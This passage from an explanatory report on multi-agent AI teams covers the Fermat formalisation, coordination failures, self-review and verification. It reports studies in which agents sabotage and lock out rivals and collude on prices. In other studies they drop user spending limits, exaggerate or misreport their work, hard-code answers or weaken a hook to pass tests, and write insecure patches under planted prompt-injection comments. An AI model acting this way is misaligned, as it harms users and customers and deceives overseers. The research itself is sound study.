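Teams also tended to help less when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, single agents averaged 52.2% and all four kinds of team did slightly worse. The 45% threshold is only a rough guide, because the statistical term behind it is no longer significant once the analysis accounts for having only six benchmarks. Trials also averaged only 4,800 reasoning tokens, far below the level at which the teams studied by Park and colleagues overtook independent copies,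 so the results may not apply to jobs that run for hours.

### Two formal proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive integers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> = *c*<sup>*n*</sup> when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. Formalising the proof means writing every step in a language such as Lean, so that a computer can check it. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete formalisation. Dozens of agents, running an internal model comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, had written it in 11 days, starting on 7 August. They used about six billion output tokens and wrote 13 million lines of Lean, with 29,500 intermediate theorems.

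The early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The work succeeded after the project switched to Prove2Me, a platform that Tianyi Peng and collaborators at Columbia University had designed for formalising mathematics. Prove2Me keeps a graph that links each statement to the smaller statements it depends on, so an agent can look up which unproved statements are ready to work on. It stores statements and proofs in separate files so that many agents can work without editing the same ones. Agents can also use ordinary language to search for existing results to reuse, according to DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia. Peng occasionally gave high-level instructions, such as which theorem to finish soon.

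In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) reported that 1,000 agents had reproduced the result in 28.7 hours without Prove2Me or a researcher directing them. One agent was the lead and the other 999 were helpers. The instructions told the lead to split up the problem and assign the parts, and told the helpers to ask the lead if a task was unclear. The agents organised the rest of the work themselves. They used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work, so the run combined a lead agent with a team's shared task list.

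Each agent worked on its own branch of the code in its own sandbox, an isolated virtual machine with no internet access. Agents submitted finished proofs to the shared main branch, where a grader checked them. When agents shared one machine instead, the researchers had to stop or restart more than half of their 100-agent runs because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

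The sandboxes could reach the outside only through a gateway, which passed requests to the model, the code repository and the database. A classifier checked every shell command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed all the team's actions offline. The harness sent the lead 19 reminders of the time remaining, each encouraging it to keep going.

The agents started with a list of 60 statements to prove (the theorem itself and 59 milestones) and a one-line description of each. They also had the necessary definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route and 47 lemmas (smaller results) that the earlier run had proved. Choosing good milestones is a large part of dividing a proof, and the researchers had already done it.

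The November run was about nine times as fast as the September one. It used 1,000 agents instead of dozens, but it also had a newer model, different tools and material from the first run. Token counts give a rough idea of where the speed came from. The November run produced about two billion output tokens, a third as many as the September run, which accounts for a factor of three. The rest came from output per hour, which rose only about threefold, much less than the number of agents did.

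Formal proofs are also unusually easy to divide. Once the exact statement of a lemma is fixed, one agent can prove it while another uses it, without either reading the other's work. Lean rejects any proof with a gap, whichever agent wrote it. The currency job has no comparable check on whether two agents mean the same thing by "price".

### The limit on speed-up

The part of a job that agents can't divide limits how much faster a team can finish it. If a share *f* of the work can be divided equally among *n* agents and the rest must be done in sequence, then by Amdahl's law the team is 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*) times as fast as one agent.

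Suppose a job takes one agent ten hours and 80% of it can be divided. Ten agents finish the divisible eight hours in 48 minutes, but the rest still takes two hours. The total is 2.8 hours, which is about 3.6 times as fast. With a thousand agents, the divisible part takes 29 seconds, but the job is still only about five times as fast, which is the limit for any number of agents.

Coordination makes this worse. In the last column below, each added agent adds 1% of the original job's time to the total, for instance because the other agents have to read its messages.

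| Agents | Speed-up if 80% can be divided | Speed-up if 99% can be divided | Speed-up if 80% can be divided and each added agent costs 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 | 9.2 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 50 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 91 | 0.1 |

With that coordination overhead, nine agents work best, and a hundred are slower than one. Real overhead depends on how the agents communicate. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve in which going from two agents to four nearly triples the total number of reasoning rounds. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that tokens per agent in application-building tasks were lowest with about eight agents and rose beyond that, although this measures token use, not time. A shared database can reduce the overhead, because a helper looks up an unclaimed task instead of exchanging messages with 998 other helpers.

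Running subagents and tool calls in parallel cut the time Anthropic's research system needed for complex questions by up to 90%. In its general guidance, however, Anthropic says that multi-agent systems often take longer overall than a single agent because they do so much more computation. It says they use three to ten times as many tokens for equivalent tasks, and that the main benefit of parallel work is thoroughness.

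### The case for one agent

The main argument for a single agent is that it can see all its earlier decisions. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued in 2025 that every action involves unstated choices, and that subagents that can't see one another's work will make conflicting decisions. It recommended a single continuous agent as the default.

In *Don't Sleep on Single-agent Systems*, Neubig similarly argues for giving one capable model general tools and all the instructions. He draws on experience with OpenHands from when GPT-4o was a leading model. He contrasts this approach with CodeR, which has separate agents for planning, reproducing a bug, locating the fault, editing and verifying. The verifier can't search for the faulty file itself because only another agent has that tool. Summaries passed between agents can also leave out something the next one needs, and developers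 have several sets of instructions to maintain. Neubig acknowledges that a long prompt costs more and can distract the model, and he would still use several agents when one has access to privileged information or when they represent different people.

Anthropic's more recent *Building agents* (2026), published in October, recommends that many companies fold their subagents into the main loop. To avoid a long prompt, the single agent loads skills, which are sets of instructions, and searches for tools only when it needs them. In comparisons across several company deployments, this design frequently produced better results than either a single huge prompt or a set of subagents, often at lower cost and with less delay. Cornelißen's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026) reports that one customer measured roughly twice the speed. Anthropic does not name the customers, which makes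 the results hard to check.

Many of these companies had given each department its own subagent, but a customer's question may not divide by department. A complaint about a late delivery may involve shipping, billing and returns, and three subagents would each need the same background. By contrast, when agents look up the boards of 60 companies, each search can run alone and the lead agent needs only the names. Anthropic still recommends subagents when a long context measurably harms performance, when tasks can run in parallel in contexts that the system can discard afterwards, or when one agent has trouble choosing tools or has conflicting instructions.

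If a developer uses several agents, Anthropic advises dividing the work by the information each part requires rather than by type of work. In one experiment with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, the agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work. An agent that builds a feature should normally write the tests too, because its context already includes how the feature is meant to behave. For the currency job, one agent should first decide how to store prices and exchange rates, since everything else depends on that. Separate agents could then handle the invoice form and the PDF layout, each writing its own tests and working from a written description of the price format.

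## Why do agents working side by side duplicate, block or mislead one another?

In the currency job, one agent could settle the price format before the others began. Agents that share a project, a market or a discussion often start without such preparation. Anthropic tested how groups of Claude agents cope with this in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026). The first experiment used a job that needs very little coordination.

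### A search for software flaws

Anthropic asked 45 agents to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had the same prompt and its own virtual machine, and all could post to a shared forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each flaw was valid and new. For comparison, the researchers ran independent agents and directed each one to a particular section of code.

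With Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (about 100,000 per flaw), and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million (about 310,000 per flaw). However, roughly half of the flaws the group found were outside the core directories, and the independent agents were told to search only inside them. Within those directories, the two methods used a similar number of tokens per flaw, so much of the group's advantage came from being free to search wherever flaws were easiest to find.

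The two searches had only 12 flaws in common, so the independent agents found nine that the group missed. The agents in the group also built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. The choice of model also mattered, since a group of Opus 4.8 agents found only 41 flaws.

If one agent overlooks a flaw, the other agents' findings are still valid. In most software projects, however, one agent's mistake can affect the others, because their code has to work together.

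### Building a game together

Anthropic then had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a browser-based text fantasy game. Each run lasted 12 hours, and the agents shared a code repository and a forum. To change the shared code, an agent opened a pull request, a proposed set of edits that takes effect only when someone merges it.

As the groups grew, the share of pull requests that agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 merged fell steeply. The groups of 80 opened 876 and 980 pull requests but closed few of them. The proposed changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

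Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their pull requests, but mainly by working in separate files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared a lot of code and still merged most of their pull requests. For each file an agent worked on, the researchers calculated the share that other agents had written. They then averaged these shares into a code-sharing score, weighting each file by the share the agent had written itself. An agent that wrote all of one file and 20% of another would score (1 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.8)/1.2, or about 0.13.

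The researchers tried two remedies. One prompt told the agents which teams to form, such as programming, art and play-testing. Another made one agent the chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it. Neither made much difference. All the groups, including those that merged their code smoothly, produced bad games that were hard to learn and did not run at human speed.

### When two agents change the same code

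It is easier to see why changes conflict when only two agents are involved. The benchmark in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent a separate request for the same project. In contradictory tasks, both agents must change the same code, and their separate solutions break when combined, although a joint solution exists. For example, one user may want a list sorted without regard to capital letters, while another wants it in descending order. Each agent rewrites the same sorting command and leaves out the other's feature. In complementary tasks, the agents write parts that must fit together, such as a function that returns data and the code that uses it.

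The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.8's combined code satisfied both requests. Costs are relative to a single agent with both requests.

| Arrangement | Success, contradictory | Cost | Success, complementary | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 1.00 | 86% | 1.00 |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 1.18 | 77% | 1.12 |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 1.17 | 57% | 1.14 |
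| Two at once, each told that the other exists | 26% | 1.14 | 60% | 1.21 |
| Two at once, able to exchange messages | 20% | 1.42 | 63% | 1.43 |
| Two at once, with messages and each other's requests | 56% | 2.74 | 83% | 1.31 |

Most agents could do their own part. In 58% of the failures on contradictory tasks with two agents working at once, each agent's code passed its own tests, but no way of combining the two passed both sets of tests. On complementary tasks, 53% of failures happened because the agents had chosen different names or data formats, even though their code merged without a conflict. The mix-up between cents and euros in the currency job would be this kind of failure.

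Messages helped little, even though the agents usually discussed the right code. They reached a concrete agreement in 59% of conversations about contradictory tasks. But about a third of messages went unread, and agents read fewer than a quarter before their first edit, because they checked for messages mainly at the start and end of a turn. The best messaging system that Mediratta and colleagues tried raised success on contradictory tasks to 32%, but cost more than twice as much as a single agent.

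Giving each agent the other's request word for word worked much better. In 85% of those conversations about contradictory tasks, the agents decided which of them owned the disputed code. Runs with an owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for runs without one. Taking turns also worked well, but with a hundred agents each would have to wait for 99 others. Showing an agent the history of earlier edits raised the share of handoffs in which it overwrote the previous agent's work from 15% to 30%. The benchmark contains only tasks that need coordination, so it doesn't measure how often such conflicts arise in ordinary projects.

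An earlier benchmark, *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), reported that pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents completed 25% of tasks, about half the rate of one agent doing both parts. Messages between the agents reduced merge conflicts but did not significantly raise success. Two agents might agree on which lines each would edit but not discuss what values their code should use. In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

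Khatua and colleagues also read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42% of them, an agent knew its partner's plan but worked as if the partner's code would not exist. In 32%, an agent failed to do what it had promised, and in the remaining 26% the agents did not exchange the necessary information. The conflict rate was 29.4% when an agent sent a plan in its first message and 51.5% otherwise.

Software can also keep agents from interfering with one another. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, tried locks that let only one agent at a time update a shared coordination file. Twenty agents slowed to the throughput of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting, and some failed while holding a lock. Cursor then let agents read the file freely and rejected any update based on out-of-date information. This was more robust, but without a hierarchy the agents avoided hard tasks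 and made small, safe changes, so Cursor split them into planners and workers.

Scheduling the work in advance avoids the waiting and the collisions if the planner can predict which tasks will overlap. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) compared three methods on nine scripted scenarios. The agents produced 13 merge conflicts with no coordination, 12 when a program warned them about overlapping edits, and none when a planner scheduled overlapping tasks at different times. The warnings failed when agents worked at the same time because the edits had already been made. Overlaps may be harder to predict in real projects than in scripted scenarios.

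### Copies that make the same choice

Agents that run the same model with similar instructions tend to act alike, even when they have many options. In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents started at the same time, and 18 of them created a Git branch (a separate line of work) called "mvp-game-loop". In a fiction workshop with no guidance on subject matter, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

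This also leads to duplicated work. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, over half chose a ray tracer (a program that computes realistic images) or a compiler that can compile itself. Although the agents could talk to one another, those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

Conformity weakens the case for running several independent copies of an agent. If five agents always make the same choice and fail on the same tasks, together they are no more likely to succeed than one agent.

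Agents that share a limited resource can also overload it by all making the same choice. In one experiment, agents managed jobs for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up programs that requested a slot 30 times per second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted only 117 jobs. In another experiment, agents played repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but everyone loses if all do it. The agents settled on the same strategy and all betrayed one another at the same moment.

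In a simulated market, agents benefited at their customers' expense by acting alike. Between three and eight agents sold goods with the same wholesale cost, each with instructions to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Anthropic then removed all direct communication, but the agents still matched prices to the penny by reading a public listings board.

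Anthropic suggests handling conflicts over resources through a central forum where agents can agree on rules. Whether this works depends on the agents' instructions and on how readily the model cooperates.

There is better evidence for a way to reduce duplicated work. In *Before the Pull Request* (Sarkar, 2026), agents recorded which tasks they had claimed and their progress in a shared log stored inside Git. The share of work that repeated a teammate's task fell from 78% to 0%, and useful output more than tripled. These results come from a test of Sarkar's own tool. A shared log also doesn't stop agents from making the same mistake on different tasks.

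### Facts that only one agent knows

A group can also go wrong when its members know different things. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts shared by all four agents favoured the wrong option. Each agent also had facts that the others didn't, which together showed that the other option was better. The agents discussed the choice and voted.

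In 400 runs per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running other models did so in only 17% to 36% of runs, below the 50% expected from a coin toss. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the groups had enough information between them. Groups of people also fail at such tasks, because members don't mention what only they know, or don't press the point once the others agree.

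Another experiment tested whether an agent could recognise a liar. The agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. The agent wasn't warned, but the reports overlapped, so the lies eventually contradicted the other scouts. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

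Agents would need opposite habits to do well in these experiments. An agent that trusts others less will resist the lying scout but may also dismiss the only colleague who has the decisive fact. Anthropic notes that people manage this tradeoff through institutions such as courts, peer review and reputation, and that agents have no equivalent yet.

Checking the claim itself is one partial substitute, but agents rarely do it. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which Claude Code, Codex and Cursor agents worked for different people or organisations and held private files. They found no case of an agent going back to a source to test another agent's factual claim. One lead agent reported "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" relying on another agent's quotations, without opening any of the pages.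 Checks happened only where the system enforced them, for example by automatically comparing two results.

Unchecked claims can become exaggerated as agents repeat them. In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich followed the AI Village, a long-running project in which agents from different companies share a group chat and pursue goals together. The agents built a tool for checking eligibility for benefits and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite and probably automated refusal. The agents treated the reply as a sign that the tool was useful and saved this in their memory files. By the end of the campaign, they were telling other organisations that Heifer's teams used the tool to check the eligibility of over 100 million people.

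### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Agents sometimes conflict because their users want different things. Anthropic based an experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use. Three copies of the same model had to rewrite the same Python program, each in a different target language, and none knew about the others at first. Each model had 120 runs of four hours.

With every model, agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work and protected their own. The researchers classed a run as ending by force if one agent shut the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all agreed on a resolution.

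The models differed most in how the conflicts ended. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of runs, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours. But more capable models were not always gentler. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out, then reversed this and agreed to a truce.

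In many of the truces, the agents apologised, removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked a person to intervene. That was sensible, because only the users can say which language they want. But in several Mythos 5 runs, the agents settled the conflict themselves with a contest to see which language performed best. The agent working in Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The other two accepted defeat and abandoned what their users had asked for.

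### A taxonomy of failures

The experiments show what can go wrong but not which failures are most common. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) tried to find out by examining the records of 150 real runs with expert annotators. They sorted the failures into 14 types in three categories. The annotators' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The dataset published with the paper has more than 1,600 labelled runs from seven systems.

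The best-known breakdown of failures covers only 210 cases. System design accounted for 44.2% of failures, including agents repeating finished steps or not recognising when a job is done. Another 32.3% were misalignment between agents, such as one ignoring another's input. In the remaining 23.5%, agents failed to verify the result properly. Fewer than a third of the failures therefore arose between agents, and some of the others, such as repeating steps or skipping a check, can also happen with a single agent.

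Cemri and colleagues tested two remedies on ChatDev, a system whose agents play the staff of a software company. Better prompts raised its success rate from 25.0% to 34.4%, and reorganising how the agents worked together raised it to 40.6%. Similar changes to another system, AG2, had mixed results.

More recent work suggests that the share of each type of failure depends heavily on the system. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applied the taxonomy to agents that can consult a stronger model, and the most common errors were ignored input and incorrect verification. Ignored input was much more common on software issues than on the other benchmark. Some failures can occur only when agents communicate, so a system whose agents exchange few messages will look better on those failures.

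The labels are also less certain than the original agreement score suggests. Three annotators in *Repair or Resample?* (2026) used four categories drawn from the taxonomy and reached a kappa of only 0.62 on the main category. Model judges given the same information also disagreed about causes in *MAESTRO* (2026). *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failed run can have several plausible causes, which may partly explain the disagreement. *AgentRx* (2026) also lists four types of failure that the taxonomy lacks, including invalid tool calls and runs in which a safety guardrail intervenes.

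### What gets lost in delegation

Both a lead agent's instructions and a subagent's report can leave something out, and the benchmark of paired requests gives a rough idea of how much this lowers success. In one arrangement, Mediratta and colleagues gave a lead agent both requests but made it delegate each one to a subagent and write no code itself. A single Opus 4.8 agent that did all the work succeeded on 62% of contradictory tasks and 86% of complementary ones. With delegation, those rates fell to 58% and 77%. For open-weight models, which anyone can download, average success fell more, from 60% to 46% on contradictory tasks and from 72% to 59% on complementary ones.

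Limits set by the user are particularly easy to lose. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that agents could drop, narrow or broaden price ceilings, renewal caps and approval requirements when relaying instructions to another agent. An agent told to buy something for at most €500 might tell another agent to buy it without mentioning the limit.

Lead agents can also miss information that other agents hold. They sometimes submitted their work before the other agents had replied, and this happened more often in larger teams. In one legal task, the lead said it had not reviewed an expert's report because the report was "not provided", although another agent had the document and the lead had never asked for it. Whether a lead contacted other agents at all depended mostly on whether its instructions named the documents they held. Shekkizhar and colleagues relied partly on automated labels, so their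 work is better evidence that these failures occur than of how often they occur.

Reports can leave out doubts as well as facts. Agents in the AI Village regularly condense their memory files, and Kozobarich observed that this can preserve a conclusion such as "That issue has been resolved" but drop the uncertainty behind it. In the next session, the agent treats the conclusion as settled. The agents tried to fix this by writing handoff notes, onboarding guides and lists of lessons learned, and they also gained a way to search the Village's history. But they seldom consulted these records, and sometimes had to relearn the same lessons.

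Putting the original wording into an agent's context works better than leaving it in a file. In the paired-request benchmark, giving agents the full text of each other's requests as well as messages nearly tripled success on contradictory tasks compared with messages alone, but nearly doubled the cost. For the currency job, the lead could start every subagent's instructions with the user's complete message, so that the agent editing the PDF layout also has the instruction not to change the invoice numbering.

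## How well can an assistant check its own work?

The agent's fix to `addMonth` passed all 42 tests, but it may still be wrong. Suppose `invoices.js` sets each invoice date by adding one month to the previous one. A customer billed on 31 January gets the next invoice on 28 February, as the test requires. Later invoices go out on 28 March, 28 April and so on, so the billing date has permanently moved from the 31st to the 28th. No test generates a third invoice, so the tests don't catch the error. This is a silent defect, an error in finished work that produces no visible failure.

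There are four ways to look for such an error before the user finds it.

| Check | What the checker works from | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| The model rereads its answer | The same conversation | More computation, but no new information |
| A fresh copy of the model reviews it | The finished work and whatever the harness passes on | A reading without the reasoning that led to the answer |
| A different model reviews it | The same material as a fresh copy | Different training, and so partly different blind spots |
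| An external check runs | The code itself | What happens when the code runs |

Rereading would catch the shifted billing date only if the model calculated a third invoice. A fresh copy of the model that receives just the edited function is unlikely to find the fault, because it lies in how `invoices.js` uses that function. A test that generates a year of invoices would expose the fault immediately, but someone has to think to write it.

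### Rereading the answer

Self-Refine, a method from 2023, has a model write an answer, criticise it and rewrite it, several times if necessary. Reflexion, from the same year, has the model write down what went wrong after an attempt and read that note before the next one. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models without outside feedback struggled to correct their own reasoning, and sometimes did worse after trying. Some of the earlier gains had depended on feedback based on the correct answers, which a user with a real question doesn't have.

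More recent results depend heavily on the task. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, had five models answer questions and then revise their answers with no tools or hints. The largest gains came on SAT, a logic puzzle in which the model must make each variable true or false so that a formula holds. Revision removed 66% of the errors on average. Finding a solution to these puzzles is hard, but checking one only requires substituting the values.

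The table shows the share of all questions where a revision fixed a wrong answer and the share where it made a right answer wrong. The reasoning puzzles are multiple-choice questions from the BBEH benchmark, and the expert questions are from Humanity's Last Exam.

| Model and task | Wrong answer fixed | Right answer spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, SAT | 32.5% | 2.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 17.9% | 0% |
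| Claude Haiku 4.5, reasoning puzzles | 12.8% | 13.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, expert questions | 10.6% | 9.3% |

On the reasoning puzzles, Haiku's revisions changed the outcome of about a quarter of the questions and slightly lowered its score. In the word-association game Codenames, Haiku replaced its clue in about 99% of turns, which amounts to guessing again rather than checking, and its score fell.

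Stronger models gained less from a second look. Stav and colleagues suggest that these models have less room to improve, or that they already correct themselves while reasoning. Lack of room can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 2.5 Pro got about two-thirds of the expert questions wrong and a second look raised its score by only about one percentage point. The experiments didn't include writing code, and the newest models in them are about a year old.

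A second attempt can raise a model's benchmark score without improving its answer, because it may put the same answer where the scoring program can find it. When *The Calibration Floor* (2026) separated this effect from real changes in the answers, most of the large gains disappeared. The smaller models changed their answers but could not identify which changes to keep. The larger models made too few useful changes to matter, although the evidence on the largest models is provisional.

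### A fresh copy or a different model

Models are lenient when they judge work they have just produced. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for real software issues and rate how likely each patch was to be correct, then used the projects' own tests to see which patches worked.

When each patch appeared in a new context, as if a user had supplied it, the model would rate a working patch higher than a broken one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the request for a rating came in a follow-up message, and to 89% when the model rated the patch in the same response that had produced it. Most of the drop came from broken patches, which received higher ratings than they had in a new context.

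The same leniency affected security reviews. The researchers used prompt injection, planting comments in the code that led models to write insecure patches. In one setting, a model reviewing its own patch in the same conversation was five times as likely to approve it.

Telling the model that it had written the patch made little difference to the bias, and letting it reason for longer did not reliably reduce it. The bias depended on where the patch appeared in the conversation and on whether the model had actually written it. When one model rated another's patch in the same position, the leniency usually shrank or disappeared. A developer who tests a model's reviewing on a fixed set of other people's code would therefore overestimate how well it reviews its own.

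The tasks were short and the models dated from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the effect in a session of several hours is unknown. The harness can still remedy it cheaply by starting a new context and handing over the finished work for review. Asking for the review in the old conversation costs less because it reuses the cached history, but the review is worse.

A fresh context doesn't make a model a thorough reviewer. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 pieces of its own work, including code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Each piece had five errors planted in it, and the model reviewed the work under four conditions.

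| Review by Opus 4.6 | Planted errors found | Flags that matched a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Same session, one review | 28% | 26% |
| Same session, second review | 23% | 21% |
| Fresh session, finished work only | 27% | 32% |
| Fresh session, with the original request | 22% | 27% |

Even the best of these reviews missed about seven in ten errors. The only statistically solid difference is that a fresh review beat a second review in the same session. Song first reported that a fresh review beat all the others, but narrowed the claim after excluding one run whose records could not be verified and finding that the ranking changed between runs. The study was small and done by one person. A program matched the flags to the planted errors by location and keywords, so it may have rejected some valid findings.

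The reviews found up to half of the factual errors but at most 18% of the errors in how the work would function in its intended setting. The shifted billing date is an error of the second kind. Khullar and colleagues got much better results, partly because their task was easier. A reviewer can give a broken patch a low mark without finding what is wrong with it.

Song also describes an earlier benchmark, *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), which tested 14 open models that do not reason before answering. The models often left an error in their own output but corrected the same error when it came from someone else. The average rate of this "blind spot" was 64.5%.

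A different model avoids most of the leniency that comes from having written the work, but it may still make the same mistakes, since companies train their models on much of the same text. An agent with a separate role can also be too lenient. The testing agent in Anthropic's game-maker project did not build the game, but it still approved work after finding real faults in it. Any reviewer also needs the user's request. If the reviewer isn't told that the user wanted the invoice numbering left alone, it has no reason to reject a renumbered invoice.

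### What passes an imperfect checker

Suppose an agent produces 100 results, of which 20 are wrong. A checker flags 70% of the wrong results and 10% of the right ones, so it catches 14 errors and raises 8 false alarms. Of the 78 results that pass, 6 are wrong, or about 8%.

If the checker shares the author's blind spots, it might catch only 30% of the errors. Then 14 of the 86 results that pass are wrong, or about 16%, compared with 20% with no checker at all. The user sees the same "review passed" message in both cases.

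In general, if a share *w* of results is wrong and the checker flags a share *c* of the wrong ones and *f* of the right ones, the share of errors among the results that pass is

*w*(1 − *c*) / [*w*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *w*)(1 − *f*)].

A second checker helps if it makes different mistakes. With the original 70% checker, 6 wrong and 72 right results pass. If a second checker is just as good and fails independently, it lets through about 2 of those wrong results and 65 of the right ones, so under 3% of what remains is wrong. If it misses the same errors as the first, as a copy of the same model might, all 6 wrong results remain.

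False alarms become a bigger problem as agents improve. If only 5 of the 100 results are wrong, the 70% checker raises 13 flags on average, and between 9 and 10 of those are false. An agent that automatically rewrites whatever the checker flags will mostly rewrite correct work, and some of those rewrites will introduce errors.

A test on real work gives similar proportions. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected reports that coding agents wrote for real developers and compared each claim with the record of what the agent had done. About a fifth of the 2,356 claims were false or unsupported. The researchers then gave GPT-6 Astra the reports and the records and asked it to find such claims.

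| Checker | False or unsupported claims caught | Sound claims wrongly flagged | Bad claims among those that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra with a one-sentence request | 60% | 4% | 9.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra with a guide to common kinds of false claim | 87% | 2% | 3.3% |

The same model with better instructions let through about a third as many bad claims. Those instructions came from other sessions in the same collection, so they may help less elsewhere. Both checkers could also compare the claims with the full record of commands and results.

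### A compiler built on tests

A good enough external check can support much longer unattended work than a reviewing model can. Lean provided such a check for the proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem. In February 2026, Carlini tried the approach on ordinary software by having 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler, a program that translates code written in the C programming language into instructions a processor can run. The compiler had to be able to build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

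The agents chose their own tasks. A short script started a new session whenever an agent finished one, and a lock file stopped two agents from taking the same task. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents read 2 billion tokens, wrote 140 million, and produced a compiler of 100,000 lines, at a cost of just under $20,000.

Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. A task like this suits external checks unusually well because compiler test suites already existed and the agents could use GCC, an established C compiler, as a reference.

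The tests caught many errors. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so Carlini added a system that ran the tests on each change and enforced them more strictly. A full run took a long time, and agents would have spent hours on it, so each agent could run a sample of 1% or 10% of the tests instead. An agent's sample stayed the same so that it could tell whether it had broken something, and samples varied across agents so that together they covered more of the suite.

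The Linux kernel was harder because it was a single large test. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. To solve this, Carlini compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC and only the rest with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault was not in the files the new compiler had compiled. If it failed, the harness could compile more of the files with GCC to narrow down the cause. Each agent could then work on a different bug. Some faults appeared only when the new compiler compiled two particular files together, and the agents had to search further to find those pairs.

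In the end, the compiler passed 99% of most test suites and could build Linux for three kinds of processor. It could also compile the database SQLite and the game Doom. But it had weaknesses that a high pass rate doesn't reveal:

- The programs it produced were less efficient than GCC's with all of GCC's optimisations turned off.
- Its own assembler and linker, which do the last steps of turning code into a program, were still buggy, so the demonstration used GCC's.
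- Starting Linux on an ordinary PC requires a small piece of 16-bit code of at most 32 kilobytes. The compiler's version was over 60, so it called GCC for that part.

The last of these is the most instructive, because Linux starts correctly whichever compiler is used, so checking that it starts can't show which one compiled it. The agents also seem to have been near the limit of their abilities, since late repairs frequently broke working features.

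Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, relays an outside review of the code by Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler projects LLVM and Clang and was generally impressed. Carlini was still uneasy about the experiment, because it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done. Carlini had worked in security testing and worried about programmers releasing software that no person had verified.

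Most jobs have no equivalent of GCC. For the currency job, someone has to decide what a correct invoice looks like before a test can check one. If the agent decides, its tests can repeat its mistakes, such as prices in the wrong unit.

### Working to pass the check

A coding agent may also pass a test without doing the task. Researchers call this test-gaming, reward hacking or task gaming. The study *why do models task game* examined it mainly in DeepSeek v4 Pro.

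In one task, the model had to add a hook, a script that checks all the project's Python files for type errors and blocks any commit that contains them. It then had to commit its own work through the hook. The project already had 258 such errors. In 69 of 100 runs, the model left them unfixed, usually writing a hook that checked only the files in the current commit, which let the commit go through.

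In another task, the model had to write a function that recognises prime numbers, but one of the six tests wrongly required it to say that 7 is not prime. The only way to pass all six was to write in the wrong answer for 7. DeepSeek did this more than ten times as often when the score was all or nothing as when it could earn partial credit.

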